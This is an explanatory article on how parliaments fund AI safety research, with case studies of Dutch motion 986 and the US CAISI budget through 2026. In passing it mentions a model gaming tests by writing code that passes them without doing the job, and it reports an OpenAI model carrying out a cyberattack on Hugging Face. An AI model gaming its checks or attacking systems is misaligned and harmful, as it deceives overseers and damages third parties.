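# Legislative funding commitments for AI safety research

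## How legislatures commit money to research

Legislative funding commitments for AI safety research are decisions by a national parliament or congress to direct public money to research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), or to call on the government to do so. Members can pass a budget, write a research programme into statute, reserve part of a research budget for safety work, or adopt a motion that asks ministers to act. A budget lets an agency pay researchers, while a motion records the majority's wish but provides no money itself.

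Much of what parliaments do about AI does not involve research funding. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running list kept by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, covered 68 countries as of its 25 May 2026 update. Its entries from Algeria to Cyprus are mostly bills, inquiries and hearings, and none describes a budget vote for AI safety research. This is weak evidence that such votes are rare, because the list's compilers look for legislation and debates rather than budget lines.

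### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research aims to measure, understand and prevent harmful or uncontrolled behaviour in AI systems. Some researchers test a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) by giving it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and recording how often it succeeds. Others study a model's internal workings, a field known as interpretability. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. These researchers try to find out which patterns in the numbers correspond to which concepts, and whether altering a pattern alters the output. A third group works on alignment, which means training a model to follow the goals its developers intended. One difficulty is that a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may write code that passes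 the tests without doing the job.

Totals for AI safety funding depend heavily on what counts as safety research. Suppose a ministry spends 100 million a year on AI research. Of this, 10 million goes to tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability and alignment, 25 million to privacy, fairness in lending decisions and the reliability of medical imaging software, and 65 million to making AI systems faster and more capable. The ministry spends 10 million on safety under a narrow definition and 35 million under a broad one. Some projects are hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, may reduce a danger and also make a better product. Funders each use their own definition, so a figure for "AI safety funding" means little unless the definition is given with it.

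### From a vote to a research result

The weakest instrument is the motion, a proposal on which a chamber votes to state a view or ask the government to act. In the Netherlands a motion can sound like an order, because the standard formula in the Dutch House of Representatives' *MPs' rights* includes the phrase "requires the government to". Members may use a motion to ask for additional funds, but according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Parliament's rights and duties*, ministers do not have to act on it. The exception is a motion of no confidence, after which they must resign.

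A Dutch motion can produce an explanation from the cabinet. Under the Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024), a letter from the Speaker of the lower house, ministers respond to a motion before the vote by leaving it to the House's judgement, advising against it, or calling it superfluous, untimely or unacceptable. If the House adopts a motion that the cabinet advised against on substance, the cabinet has to report, unprompted and as soon as possible, how it is carrying the motion out. A motion that ministers did not oppose may get less follow-up, because its sponsor has to request a report through the relevant committee.

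Authorisation is a stronger step, used mainly in the United States. An authorising statute creates or continues a programme and may set the most that Congress can appropriate for it, but does not provide the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that Congress may later provide less than it authorised, or nothing, even where the statute authorises "not less than" a certain amount. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, which covers fiscal year 2021, describes the authorised amount as guidance to a future Congress. An authorisation of appropriations may also expire after a few years.

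The money comes from an appropriation, a law that permits the government to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. Both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. If the bills are late, Congress can pass continuing resolutions, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding in the absence of regular appropriations. They usually continue funding at roughly the previous year's level, which is a problem for a new research programme that had no funding that year.

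Congress can fund a research programme without first passing an authorisation for it. House rules since 1837 and Senate rules since 1850 have required the authorisation to come first, and a member can object on the floor to an "unauthorized" appropriation. But the chambers made these rules for themselves and can waive them, and Saturno notes that once Congress enacts such an appropriation, the agency can spend it. A programme can also be authorised and receive no money. The authorisation still matters, because an agency may perform only functions for which it has legal authority in some form, and its statutory duties survive a year in which Congress fails to fund them. An authorisation gives a programme direction and some permanence, which are worth having if the next minister or majority has other interests.

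An appropriation often covers a whole agency or a broad heading. In the United States, agency officials divide the money guided by the explanatory statement, a document accompanying the act that describes how Congress expects them to split it, sometimes with a minimum or maximum for one purpose. The statement's legal weight is doubtful. Saturno reports that the congressional audit office uses the principle that legislative history is not legislation and that the intent of Congress must be found in the act itself. Officials still have strong political reasons to follow the statement, because the committees that wrote it also write their next budget.

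Dutch ministers have similar discretion. The finance ministry's guidance note *Budgetrecht van het parlement* (2025) treats the sum in a budget law as a maximum. If parliament votes to raise it, the minister may still leave the extra money unspent.

After the division, the agency invites proposals, reviewers assess them, and officials sign contracts or grant agreements with the universities, companies or institutes they have chosen. Signing gives the money added protection. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verbetering verantwoording en begroting* (2020), the Dutch finance minister explained that awarding a subsidy or signing a contract creates a financial commitment, and that each ministry's budget shows how much of its cash is already "legally committed". Members of parliament can, in principle, redirect the rest, even if the ministry has plans for it. A programme that parliament approved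 in January is therefore easy to cut if it has signed no agreements by autumn.

The agency generally pays in instalments, as the researchers hire staff and buy computing time. Weak proposals, slow recruitment or a change of government can delay the money. In the United States, a president who wants to cancel appropriated money must ask Congress to rescind it under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and may withhold it for up to 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. Results may be published years after the vote, or the research may fail.

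### An invented example

Suppose a legislature authorises 50 million a year for five years for a new AI safety programme. The headline figure is then 250 million.

| Stage | What happens | First-year sum, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The statute allows up to 50 million a year | 50 |
| Appropriation | The budget committees find room for less, and both chambers agree | 12 |
| Allocation | The agency keeps 2 million for its own staff and puts 4 million into technical standards for AI products | 6 |
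| Grants | Reviewers find good proposals worth 5 million, to run for three years | 5 |
| Payment | Universities draw the first instalment by the end of the year | 1.5 |

Nobody in this example has broken a rule, yet the researchers have received only 3% of the sum authorised for the year and 0.6% of the headline figure. Those percentages slightly understate the funding, since another 3.5 million should reach the researchers under the signed grants. The best single estimate of the safety research funded by the first year's vote is probably 5 million, or 9 million if safety is defined broadly enough to include the work on standards. Figures from different countries are comparable only when they come from the same stage of the funding process. Comparing one country's authorisation with another's grant payments would make the first country look more generous by a factor of ten or more for that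 reason alone.

### Who may propose spending

Legislatures also differ in whether an ordinary member can put money into a budget in the first place.

The US Congress can write spending law itself. Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury except under "Appropriations made by Law", and Section 5 lets each chamber set its own procedure. The president sends a budget request every year, but Congress may add programmes to it or refuse to fund those it includes. Saturno explains that when a senator proposes a floor amendment to increase a programme's funding, the new total must stay within the authorised amount if a statute names one. A large authorisation is therefore useful even when nobody expects Congress to fund it in full, because it leaves room for later increases.

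In systems of the British, or Westminster, type, only the government may propose spending. Under Standing Order No. 48, the House of Commons will not proceed on any motion for a charge on public revenue "unless recommended from the Crown", which here means ministers (UK Parliament, *Recommendation from Crown required on application relating to public money*). An order of 1811 had much the same content. *Queen's recommendation*, in Erskine May, the standard guide to British parliamentary practice, describes the recommendation as a technical form that ensures only the government of the day can initiate spending.

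Standing Order No. 49, in the UK Parliament's *Certain proceedings relating to public money*, requires a resolution of the House of Commons for any charge on public revenue. The government submits its yearly spending plans, called the Estimates, to the House for approval. *Financial scrutiny the estimates cycle* traces the practice of granting money only for the year ahead, which covered all civil spending by 1830. Members can reject or reduce an Estimate, but they need a minister's agreement to increase it, for example by adding £50 million for AI safety.

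The House of Commons appears to give spending plans little scrutiny. Charles Walker, writing as a member of the House in *Why it's time for a House of Commons Budget Committee*, said it had approved more than £300 billion in a single month after a cursory debate. He was arguing for a new committee and had reason to stress the problem, but he also cited a lengthy inquiry by the Procedure Committee, which judged members' ability to scrutinise spending plans "at best limited". A British vote for AI safety funding is therefore usually better evidence of what ministers wanted than of what Parliament wanted.

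Canada puts the same restriction in its constitution. Section 54 of the Constitution Act, 1867 bars the House of Commons from passing a spending measure unless the governor general, acting for the government, has first recommended it. South Korea does not have a Westminster system, but article 57 of its constitution has a similar effect. The National Assembly needs the executive's consent to increase an item of spending or create a new one.

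Dutch members of parliament have more power over budgets than British or Canadian ones. The *Netherlands Constitution* requires the government's budgets to take the form of law (article 105) and lets the lower house amend government bills (article 84). The upper house may only approve or reject a budget bill, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *The right to approve and amend budget bills*. A member of the lower house who wants money for AI safety research can therefore propose either a motion, which is a general request, or an amendment, which changes the sums in the budget law.

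An amendment takes more work. It must fit under the government's spending ceiling, and the finance minister warned in a 2020 letter that the cabinet would advise against any amendment without adequate financial cover, so the member has to find something to cut. If the cut falls in another ministry's budget, the member needs matching amendments to both budgets. An amendment is also weaker if it only moves money within one budget article, which is a fairly broad heading. Members vote on the total for each article, so the total in the law stays the same and the new division appears only in the attached explanation.

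Dutch ministers do not always accept that an amendment differs from a motion. In *Motie van het lid Kostić c.s*, a text from the 2025 budget debates, Kostić says the lower house amended the education and science budget to phase out subsidies for experiments on monkeys by 2030. The minister then told the upper house that the ministry would treat the amendment as a motion and would not carry it out. Kostić objected that the amendment had become part of the budget law. This is one side's account, but it suggests that even a successful amendment on research money needs somebody to follow it up.

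### Six questions for any commitment

These differences make it risky to rank countries by the sums in their announcements. It is more useful to put the same questions to each decision:

- Is it binding, and on whom?
- How much money does it involve, and at which stage did somebody measure the sum?
- How long does it last? A five-year plan may still depend on five yearly votes.
- To whom does the money go: a government institute, universities, companies?
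- For what work, and on whose definition of safety?
- Who checks what happened to it?

The formal arrangements for checking spending afterwards look fairly solid. Article 76 of the Dutch constitution gives the General Chamber of Audit the task of examining state revenue and spending. Dutch ministers present their annual reports in May, and both chambers then decide whether to discharge them of responsibility for the year's finances. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office investigates the use of public money for Congress. Walker complained about scrutiny beforehand but praised the Commons Public Accounts Committee for its work after the event. But financial auditors are poorly placed to judge whether an interpretability grant improved anyone's understanding of how models work. Other researchers have to judge that, and a legislature that wants their assessment has to arrange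 for it when it sets up the programme.

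## The Netherlands: a motion without a budget

On 28 March 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of the Dutch lower house for the liberal party D66, proposed that the government look into ways of encouraging AI safety research. The House unanimously adopted her motion, no. 986, a week later. More than three years later, no known research funding has been traced to that vote.

### What the motion asked for

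Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, asked the government to consider how it could encourage AI safety research ("AI-safetyonderzoek"), for example at an organisation like NWO, the national research council that awards grants to scientists. She cited the rapid development of AI applications and a warning by the WRR, the government's scientific advisory council, about bringing these applications into line with society's norms and values. She called this AI alignment and concluded that it needed new research.

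The operative Dutch words are "te bezien hoe", to look into how. A ministry can comply by looking into the question and concluding that existing grants are encouragement enough. "How" is slightly stronger than "whether" because it assumes the government can do something. But "encourage" is also vague, since a minister can encourage research with €10 million in funding or only a conference speech.

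The motion specifies no amount or deadline, so members have no budget line to look up the following year and no date after which the government is late. It names NWO only as an example, so no organisation had a firm reason to expect money or to complain when it did not arrive. Dekker-Abdulaziz also did not ask the government to report back to the House.

She also defined safety research broadly. Alignment in her motion means agreement with "our norms and values" as human beings rather than with a developer's goals, so alignment research could easily include work on discrimination by government algorithms. Most speakers in the debate were worried about discrimination, and a ministry could have cited work on that subject as its response to the motion.

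### Seventeen seconds of speaking time

The occasion was a "two-minute debate", a short plenary session in which members follow up a committee meeting, mostly by tabling motions. Dekker-Abdulaziz used most of her time on TikTok and access to personal data. According to the Tweede Kamer's transcript, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), she had seventeen seconds left when she turned to AI safety. No other member asked about the motion.

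State Secretary Van Huffelen, speaking for the government, responded to the motion in two sentences. She described it as a proposal to do a study on AI safety and left it to the House's judgement. In the text, Dekker-Abdulaziz had instead asked how the government could get more scientists to work on the subject. A single commissioned report would satisfy a request for a study, but nobody corrected Van Huffelen's description.

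The Tweede Kamer's official record, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), shows that the House adopted no. 986 unanimously on 4 April. The House voted that day on ten motions from the debate. All four that Van Huffelen had left to the House passed, three of them unanimously. Of the six she had advised against, five failed and one passed after its sponsor reworded it. The government's lack of objection therefore probably contributed a good deal to the unanimous vote on no. 986, so the vote is weak evidence that AI safety research had strong support in every party.

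In one of the rejected motions, Leijten, a member for the Socialist Party, asked the government to organise and equip the data protection authority to supervise algorithms. Equipping an authority costs money, and D66 was among the parties that voted against. Some members may have objected to the cost, but others may have found the motion superfluous, because Van Huffelen had said that the government was already doing what Leijten wanted and had provided funds.

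### After the vote

Van Huffelen was poorly placed to carry out the request. She was responsible for digital policy at the interior ministry, while NWO gets its core budget from the ministry of education, culture and science. The cabinet resigned in July 2023, three months after the vote. Because she had not opposed the motion, the House's rules left it to the sponsor to ask what had been done about it.

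No government letter reporting on motion 986 has surfaced, nor has an NWO call for proposals that refers to it. Ministers may still have answered the motion in a larger policy paper, and NWO may have funded alignment research without mentioning the motion.

The Dutch government published a vision on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, in January 2024, and reports at the time mentioned €204.5 million alongside it. The vision resulted from motion no. 1003, not from motion 986. In that motion, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) asked for a comprehensive vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI. It replaced no. 998, which came from a different debate from motion 986 and appears in a separate list of votes, the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*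 (2023).

It is unclear how much of that sum, if any, went to safety research. A later letter to parliament gives some idea of where national AI money tends to go. Rijksoverheid's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025) lists building up knowledge, building infrastructure and protecting public values among the purposes of AI investments from the National Growth Fund. Protecting public values might count as safety under a broad definition, but under a narrow one, the €204.5 million is best left out of any total without a breakdown.

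### Later motions asked for strategies, advice and computing power

A year after the vote on no. 986, three members from different parties raised concerns closer to those of AI safety researchers. Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, mentioned automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and the risk that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems. They asked the government to map these threats, along with measures that could make the country more resilient. They also wanted an international diplomatic strategy against the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems, but did not ask for research funding.

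Here the government did follow up, but slowly. In its December 2025 letter, Rijksoverheid linked the international AI strategy it was then writing to a promise made in response to a Six Dijkstra motion of 14 May 2024 (no. 1160), probably a revised version of the April text. The strategy reached the House on 3 July 2026, almost 26 months after that motion. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy, gives this date in her answers to parliamentary questions, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*. She lists the strategy's aims as prosperity, competitiveness and strategic autonomy, with safety among the values that AI should respect. The sponsors had wanted diplomacy against dangerous systems, so they may have been disappointed, though they could now compare the strategy with their request.

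The contrast with motion 986 probably arises because a ministry can write a strategy with the officials it already employs, while university research needs grants, and somebody has to find room for them in a budget.

The next request for advice came in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, 2025), which proposed a council of independent experts to advise the government, without waiting to be asked, on the opportunities and risks of AI. Such a council might recommend funding for safety research, but the motion described its task as advisory.

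*Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (2026) mentions research, but as a way to make European AI more capable. Klos and Dassen proposed the motion on 16 June 2026, four days after the American company Anthropic had switched off two of its models worldwide following a US export control decision. They wanted the Netherlands and its European partners to improve the conditions for developing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The conditions they listed were computing infrastructure, research and talent, and their stated aim was strategic autonomy. Some of the research might also improve safety, but the motion should not be counted as a safety commitment.

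Two D66 members asked Aerdts to reconsider the government's position that it had no room in the budget to join a European tender for very large AI computing centres. She replied in August that the government still favoured centres financed entirely by the market. They also asked about a Dutch institute within ELLIS, a European network for AI research, and she answered that the national budget set aside no money for one.

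### From research grants to a safety institute

By then the Dutch discussion of AI safety had moved away from grants. The same two members pointed out that the Netherlands, unlike the United Kingdom and the United States, had no public institute able to test frontier models. Aerdts answered that several ministries were studying possible designs for an independent AI safety institute, using the UK AI Security Institute as an example. She expected an advisory report in September 2026, after which the cabinet would decide whether to set up an institute and what tasks and powers to give it.

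TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, examined the same subject in 2026. Its study includes an analysis of AI safety scenarios, chapters on the rise of safety institutes, a market consultation and Dutch AI safety initiatives, and recommendations. Aerdts did not say who would write the advice she was expecting, so the study may or may not be part of it. It is also unclear who commissioned the study and whether the government has replied to it.

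On 17 September, two days after the government presented its 2027 budget, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he wanted a Dutch AI safety institute, in response to a proposal by Volt leader Dassen, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). The cabinet had still not committed itself by 6 November, when Aerdts released a 28-page letter on AI policy, as reported in Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026). According to the accompanying announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), the cabinet was investigating the "possible" creation of an institute.

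IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) reported a total of €120 million in new money for infrastructure, safety and support for smaller firms. The Dutch word "veiligheid" means both safety and security. The cabinet's announcement mentions cyberattacks, disinformation and dependence on foreign companies under that heading, so much of the safety share could go to cybersecurity. Research on how AI systems themselves behave might get a substantial part of the €120 million or none of it.

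An institute would not necessarily do what Dekker-Abdulaziz had in mind, either, because it could spend its whole budget on its own staff and on testing models. That may well be a better use of public money than university grants, but her request about NWO would be no further along than it was in 2023.

### Was the motion worth having?

There is a reasonable case for motions like this one. They can pass quickly, and the House adopted this one seven days after Dekker-Abdulaziz read it out. They also let parties that disagree about almost everything else agree on something, and officials and scientists can quote a unanimously adopted motion when arguing for funds. A member who had insisted on a sum in March 2023 might have ended up with nothing.

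It is harder to judge whether the motion put AI safety on the agenda. The subject is there now, and the prime minister favours an institute. But the questions that Aerdts answered in August 2026 arose from the sudden loss of access to American models, and she did not mention motion 986 in her twelve pages of answers. Events in 2026 seem to explain the government's interest better than a vote three years earlier.

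The case against is that members agreed easily because the motion cost nothing and bound no one. Promises to the House could be delayed even when members had asked for something specific. In the Tweede Kamer's transcript, Leijten complains that she is still waiting for the results of a motion on anti-fraud algorithms that the House had adopted almost a year earlier, in May 2022. Van Huffelen promised to try to send a letter that week. Rahimi, a member for the liberal-conservative VVD, had brought no motion, only a long list of questions. When he asked when he would get the answers, Van Huffelen said she would try to send them within three weeks, but she gave Dekker-Abdulaziz no date.

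She would probably not have lost many votes with a firmer text. In the same debate, Slootweg, a Christian Democrat, made a bigger demand than a letter on research funding by the end of the year. He proposed that all government organisations tell residents within two years which algorithms and personal data they use in decisions. Van Huffelen called the deadline complicated but left the motion to the House, which adopted it unanimously.

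A budget amendment would have required much more than a motion. If a member had proposed in autumn 2023 to move a hypothetical €5 million within the education and science budget to NWO for AI safety research, they would have had to choose the sum, find something to cut, and explain what counted as safety research. The minister would have had to give an opinion on an actual cost. Some parties would probably have voted no, and the amendment might well have failed.

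Success would not have guaranteed the research, as the dispute over experiments on monkeys shows. One year's funding is also a poor basis for hiring a doctoral student for four years. But the House could have asked about a specific figure when the ministry presented its accounts.

Members can propose a motion in spring to see whether a majority is interested, then an amendment in autumn to test whether that majority will pay. Nobody appears to have followed motion 986 with an amendment. Dekker-Abdulaziz could have made that easier by asking for a reply before the autumn budget debates, when members can still change the sums.

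## United States: yearly appropriations for the federal AI centre

The US Congress has funded a federal AI centre every year since fiscal 2024 but has never passed a law to create it. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The centre kept many of its functions, including testing advanced AI models.

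An administration can create or rename an office like this without a vote, but it needs Congress to pay the staff. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

Congress carried that figure over from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025 because it never passed a regular budget for the second year. In March 2024 NIST (2024) had asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards across the agency in fiscal 2025. Instead, a continuing act of 15 March 2025 extended the arrangements in the fiscal 2024 explanatory statement until the end of September, as Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, noted in a letter on NIST's funding.

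### The act that carried the money

The fiscal 2026 money came through H.R. 6938, a package of three spending bills that included the one for Commerce, Justice and Science. The House passed it on 8 January 2026 by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate did so a week later by 82 to 15. President Trump signed it into law on 23 January as Public Law 119-74, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 6938* (2026).

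This act is separate from H.R. 7148, a larger package that the House approved on 3 February by 217 votes to 214. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) lists that package's contents, which do not include the Commerce, Justice and Science bill. Confusing the two would attribute the centre's money to the wrong law and make the funding look much more contentious than it was.

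The lopsided votes on H.R. 6938 are weak evidence of support for the centre, which accounted for $10 million of a $78 billion Commerce, Justice and Science bill. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026) shows that the House debated the package for one hour under a rule that allowed no floor amendments, so members could not vote separately on the centre's budget. None of the 40 amendments members had submitted concerned NIST.

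### A floor of $55 million and a ceiling of $10 million

The act gives NIST a single sum for its research account. The AI figures are in the explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes. NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on its ongoing AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through the centre to advance research, standards and testing.

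"No less than" sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's total spending on AI. "Up to" sets only a maximum for the centre, so NIST could give it $10 million, $4 million or nothing, as long as it met the overall minimum. Congress protected NIST's AI research as a whole but not the centre. An official who disliked the centre could move its money to other AI projects at the agency and still comply with both phrases.

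The $10 million is part of the $55 million, so adding them to get $65 million counts the centre twice. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts all its AI work in fiscal 2026 at $56 million, and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, treats the centre as part of that line. If Congress had meant two separate sums, NIST would have had only about $46 million for its other AI work, well below the $55 million floor.

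*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) gives the correct total but divides it into $10 million for a "new" centre and $45 million for AI research programmes. The centre was more than two years old by then. Congress did not specify the $45 million, which is the least NIST can spend on AI outside the centre if it respects both the floor and the ceiling.

The amount the centre received is somewhat uncertain. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives the centre's starting point for the next budget as $11 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling. The House committee's paper implies nearly the same figure. The difference may come from an adjustment for rising costs, since NIST added $0.9 million for these to its AI line before requesting anything new. The safer figure for what Congress allowed in fiscal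 2026 is $10 million.

Normally, a conference committee of members from both chambers settles the differences between their bills and explains the result. For this act, Tom Cole, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, submitted the explanatory statement instead. The text on the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* page treats his statement "as if it were" one from a conference committee. The legal weight of such statements is doubtful, so NIST would probably not break a statute if it missed the $55 million floor.

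According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to submit a spending plan to the appropriations committees within 45 days of enactment, and needed the committees' approval before cutting or reallocating money for any listed programme. The deadline was 9 March. On 16 June, Gates and Szakal presented a timeline that showed the fiscal 2026 plan under review in the executive branch. The committees had apparently not yet received it, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

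### The AI money in NIST's budget

NIST received $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. The $55 million for AI is 3% of that, and the centre's $10 million is about 0.5%. But $663 million of the total is for projects that individual members of Congress requested for particular non-profit institutions, and NIST cannot use that money for its own research. The table, based on figures from Gates and Szakal, separates out these local projects.

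| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Members' local projects | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

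Federal Budget IQ reports that NIST's research account rose by $392 million between 2025 and 2026. Local projects account for the entire rise, while funding for the laboratories fell by $13 million. NIST (2026) planned to protect a few priorities, including the emerging technologies programme, which contains AI, and to spread the reduction over its other work. Cuts to other measurement research therefore paid for part of the AI floor.

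The president's fiscal 2026 request would have cut NIST's funding by $325 million from the year before, to roughly $830 million, MeriTalk reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* says that the act rejected a $150 million cut to research and standards work. It uses partisan language, calling the proposed cuts "draconian", but the enacted figures support the claim that Congress refused most of them.

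The $55 million figure overstates funding for AI safety research because NIST's AI work extends well beyond the centre. For example, NIST has a partnership on AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and expects the partnership to produce breakthroughs in applied science. Projects like this may be good uses of public money without making any AI system safer. The centre's $10 million is closer to a narrow definition of safety research, although it also pays for work on technical standards.

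### What the centre did with it

Ten million dollars does not pay for many people who could otherwise work for an AI company. In its 2027 request, NIST asked for $16.1 million to expand the centre, including 34 new posts, which it counted as 25 full-time staff because people would start during the year. At those rates, $10 million would support between 15 and 21 people. This estimate is rough because the request may include computing and contracts that cost more or less than the centre's current ones.

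Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as small but widely respected for its technical talent. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff.

Most of the centre's work is evaluation. In late 2025 it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones, including their possible effects on national security. It also tests American companies' models, under agreements that give it no power over releases. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that this testing was continuing in 2026. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before an export control decision that led the company to switch off two of its models.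 The centre's findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

The administration made the centre's work harder to follow during the year. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In May the Department of Commerce took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, and the agreements may have continued. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

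System cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its risks, offer some indirect evidence of what the funding achieved. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none by the US centre. Companies choose what their cards include, and the centre may have shared sensitive findings privately. Still, the comparison is not encouraging, and the public has had little other evidence since June.

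### The 2027 budget, still unfinished

In his next request, in April 2026, the president treated the centre differently from the rest of NIST. He asked for $853.9 million for the agency, a 28% cut even with local projects excluded, but proposed raising the AI line from $56 million to $73 million. AI was the only programme in NIST's list of changes to get an increase.

Most of the new money was for the centre, whose budget would almost triple. The House Science Committee puts the new total at $27 million. Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million, apparently because they count the entire increase in the AI budget line, including the adjustment for costs, as money for the centre.

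About $11 million of the increase was for testing American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, which is safety research on almost any definition. Another $5 million was for research on frontier models, publishing evaluations of them, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The last purpose is hard to count as safety. Two months later, the administration stopped the centre from publishing any evaluations.

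On 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, among them Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the software company Workday, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. They asked Congress to exceed the previous year's $55 million and $10 million but did not name a figure. The president had by then requested far more than $10 million for the centre, so their request was less of a challenge to the White House than it would have been a year earlier.

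The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, which the committee's Democrats complained was $119 million less than the year before. That is also slightly less than the president requested, so a large increase for the centre would require deeper cuts elsewhere in the laboratories than he had proposed.

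The Senate was slower, with a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) dated 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST a total of $1.1 billion and mentions AI among the fields it should support. By mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced a meeting to debate the year's spending bills. None of these totals determines the centre's share, which will depend on the explanatory statement for the final act.

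The government has been running on a stopgap law signed on 2 September and lasting until 11 December 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, says the law provides funding largely at fiscal 2026 levels. It also reports that Congress had passed none of the regular appropriations bills when the fiscal year began.

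By late November, Congress had not agreed on overall spending totals, and the White House was already seeking exceptions in another stopgap funding bill. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mentions exceptions for munitions, a battleship and missile defence. Without its own exception, the centre would stay at about $10 million a year for as long as Congress keeps extending the old budget, although the president wants nearly three times that amount for it.

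### Is a yearly budget the problem?

Congress has good reasons to set the centre's budget every year. AI changes quickly, and a five-year budget written in 2023 could have committed money to tests that were useless by 2026. A yearly budget also lets members respond early to new events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing the next day as a reason to give the centre more resources. Members can also add conditions to the funding, such as requiring the centre to publish its evaluations. In January 2026 the yearly vote protected NIST from most of the cuts the president wanted.

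But Congress has made little use of this flexibility. It gave the centre the same amount each year for three years while the models the centre tests became far more capable.

The usual argument for longer funding concerns staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the centre needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty" in government. A researcher considering two years away from a company would reasonably want to know whether the centre will have a budget in the second year. However, Kratsios stressed that these experts can easily earn more in the private sector. A longer appropriation would not fix that problem unless it was also larger.

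The complaint about delays is more convincing. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but the centre's appropriation became law almost four months later, after a record government shutdown. If the spending plan was still under review in June, managers worked through most of the fiscal year without formal approval of how to divide the money. Such delays make it hard to recruit for a new evaluation team.

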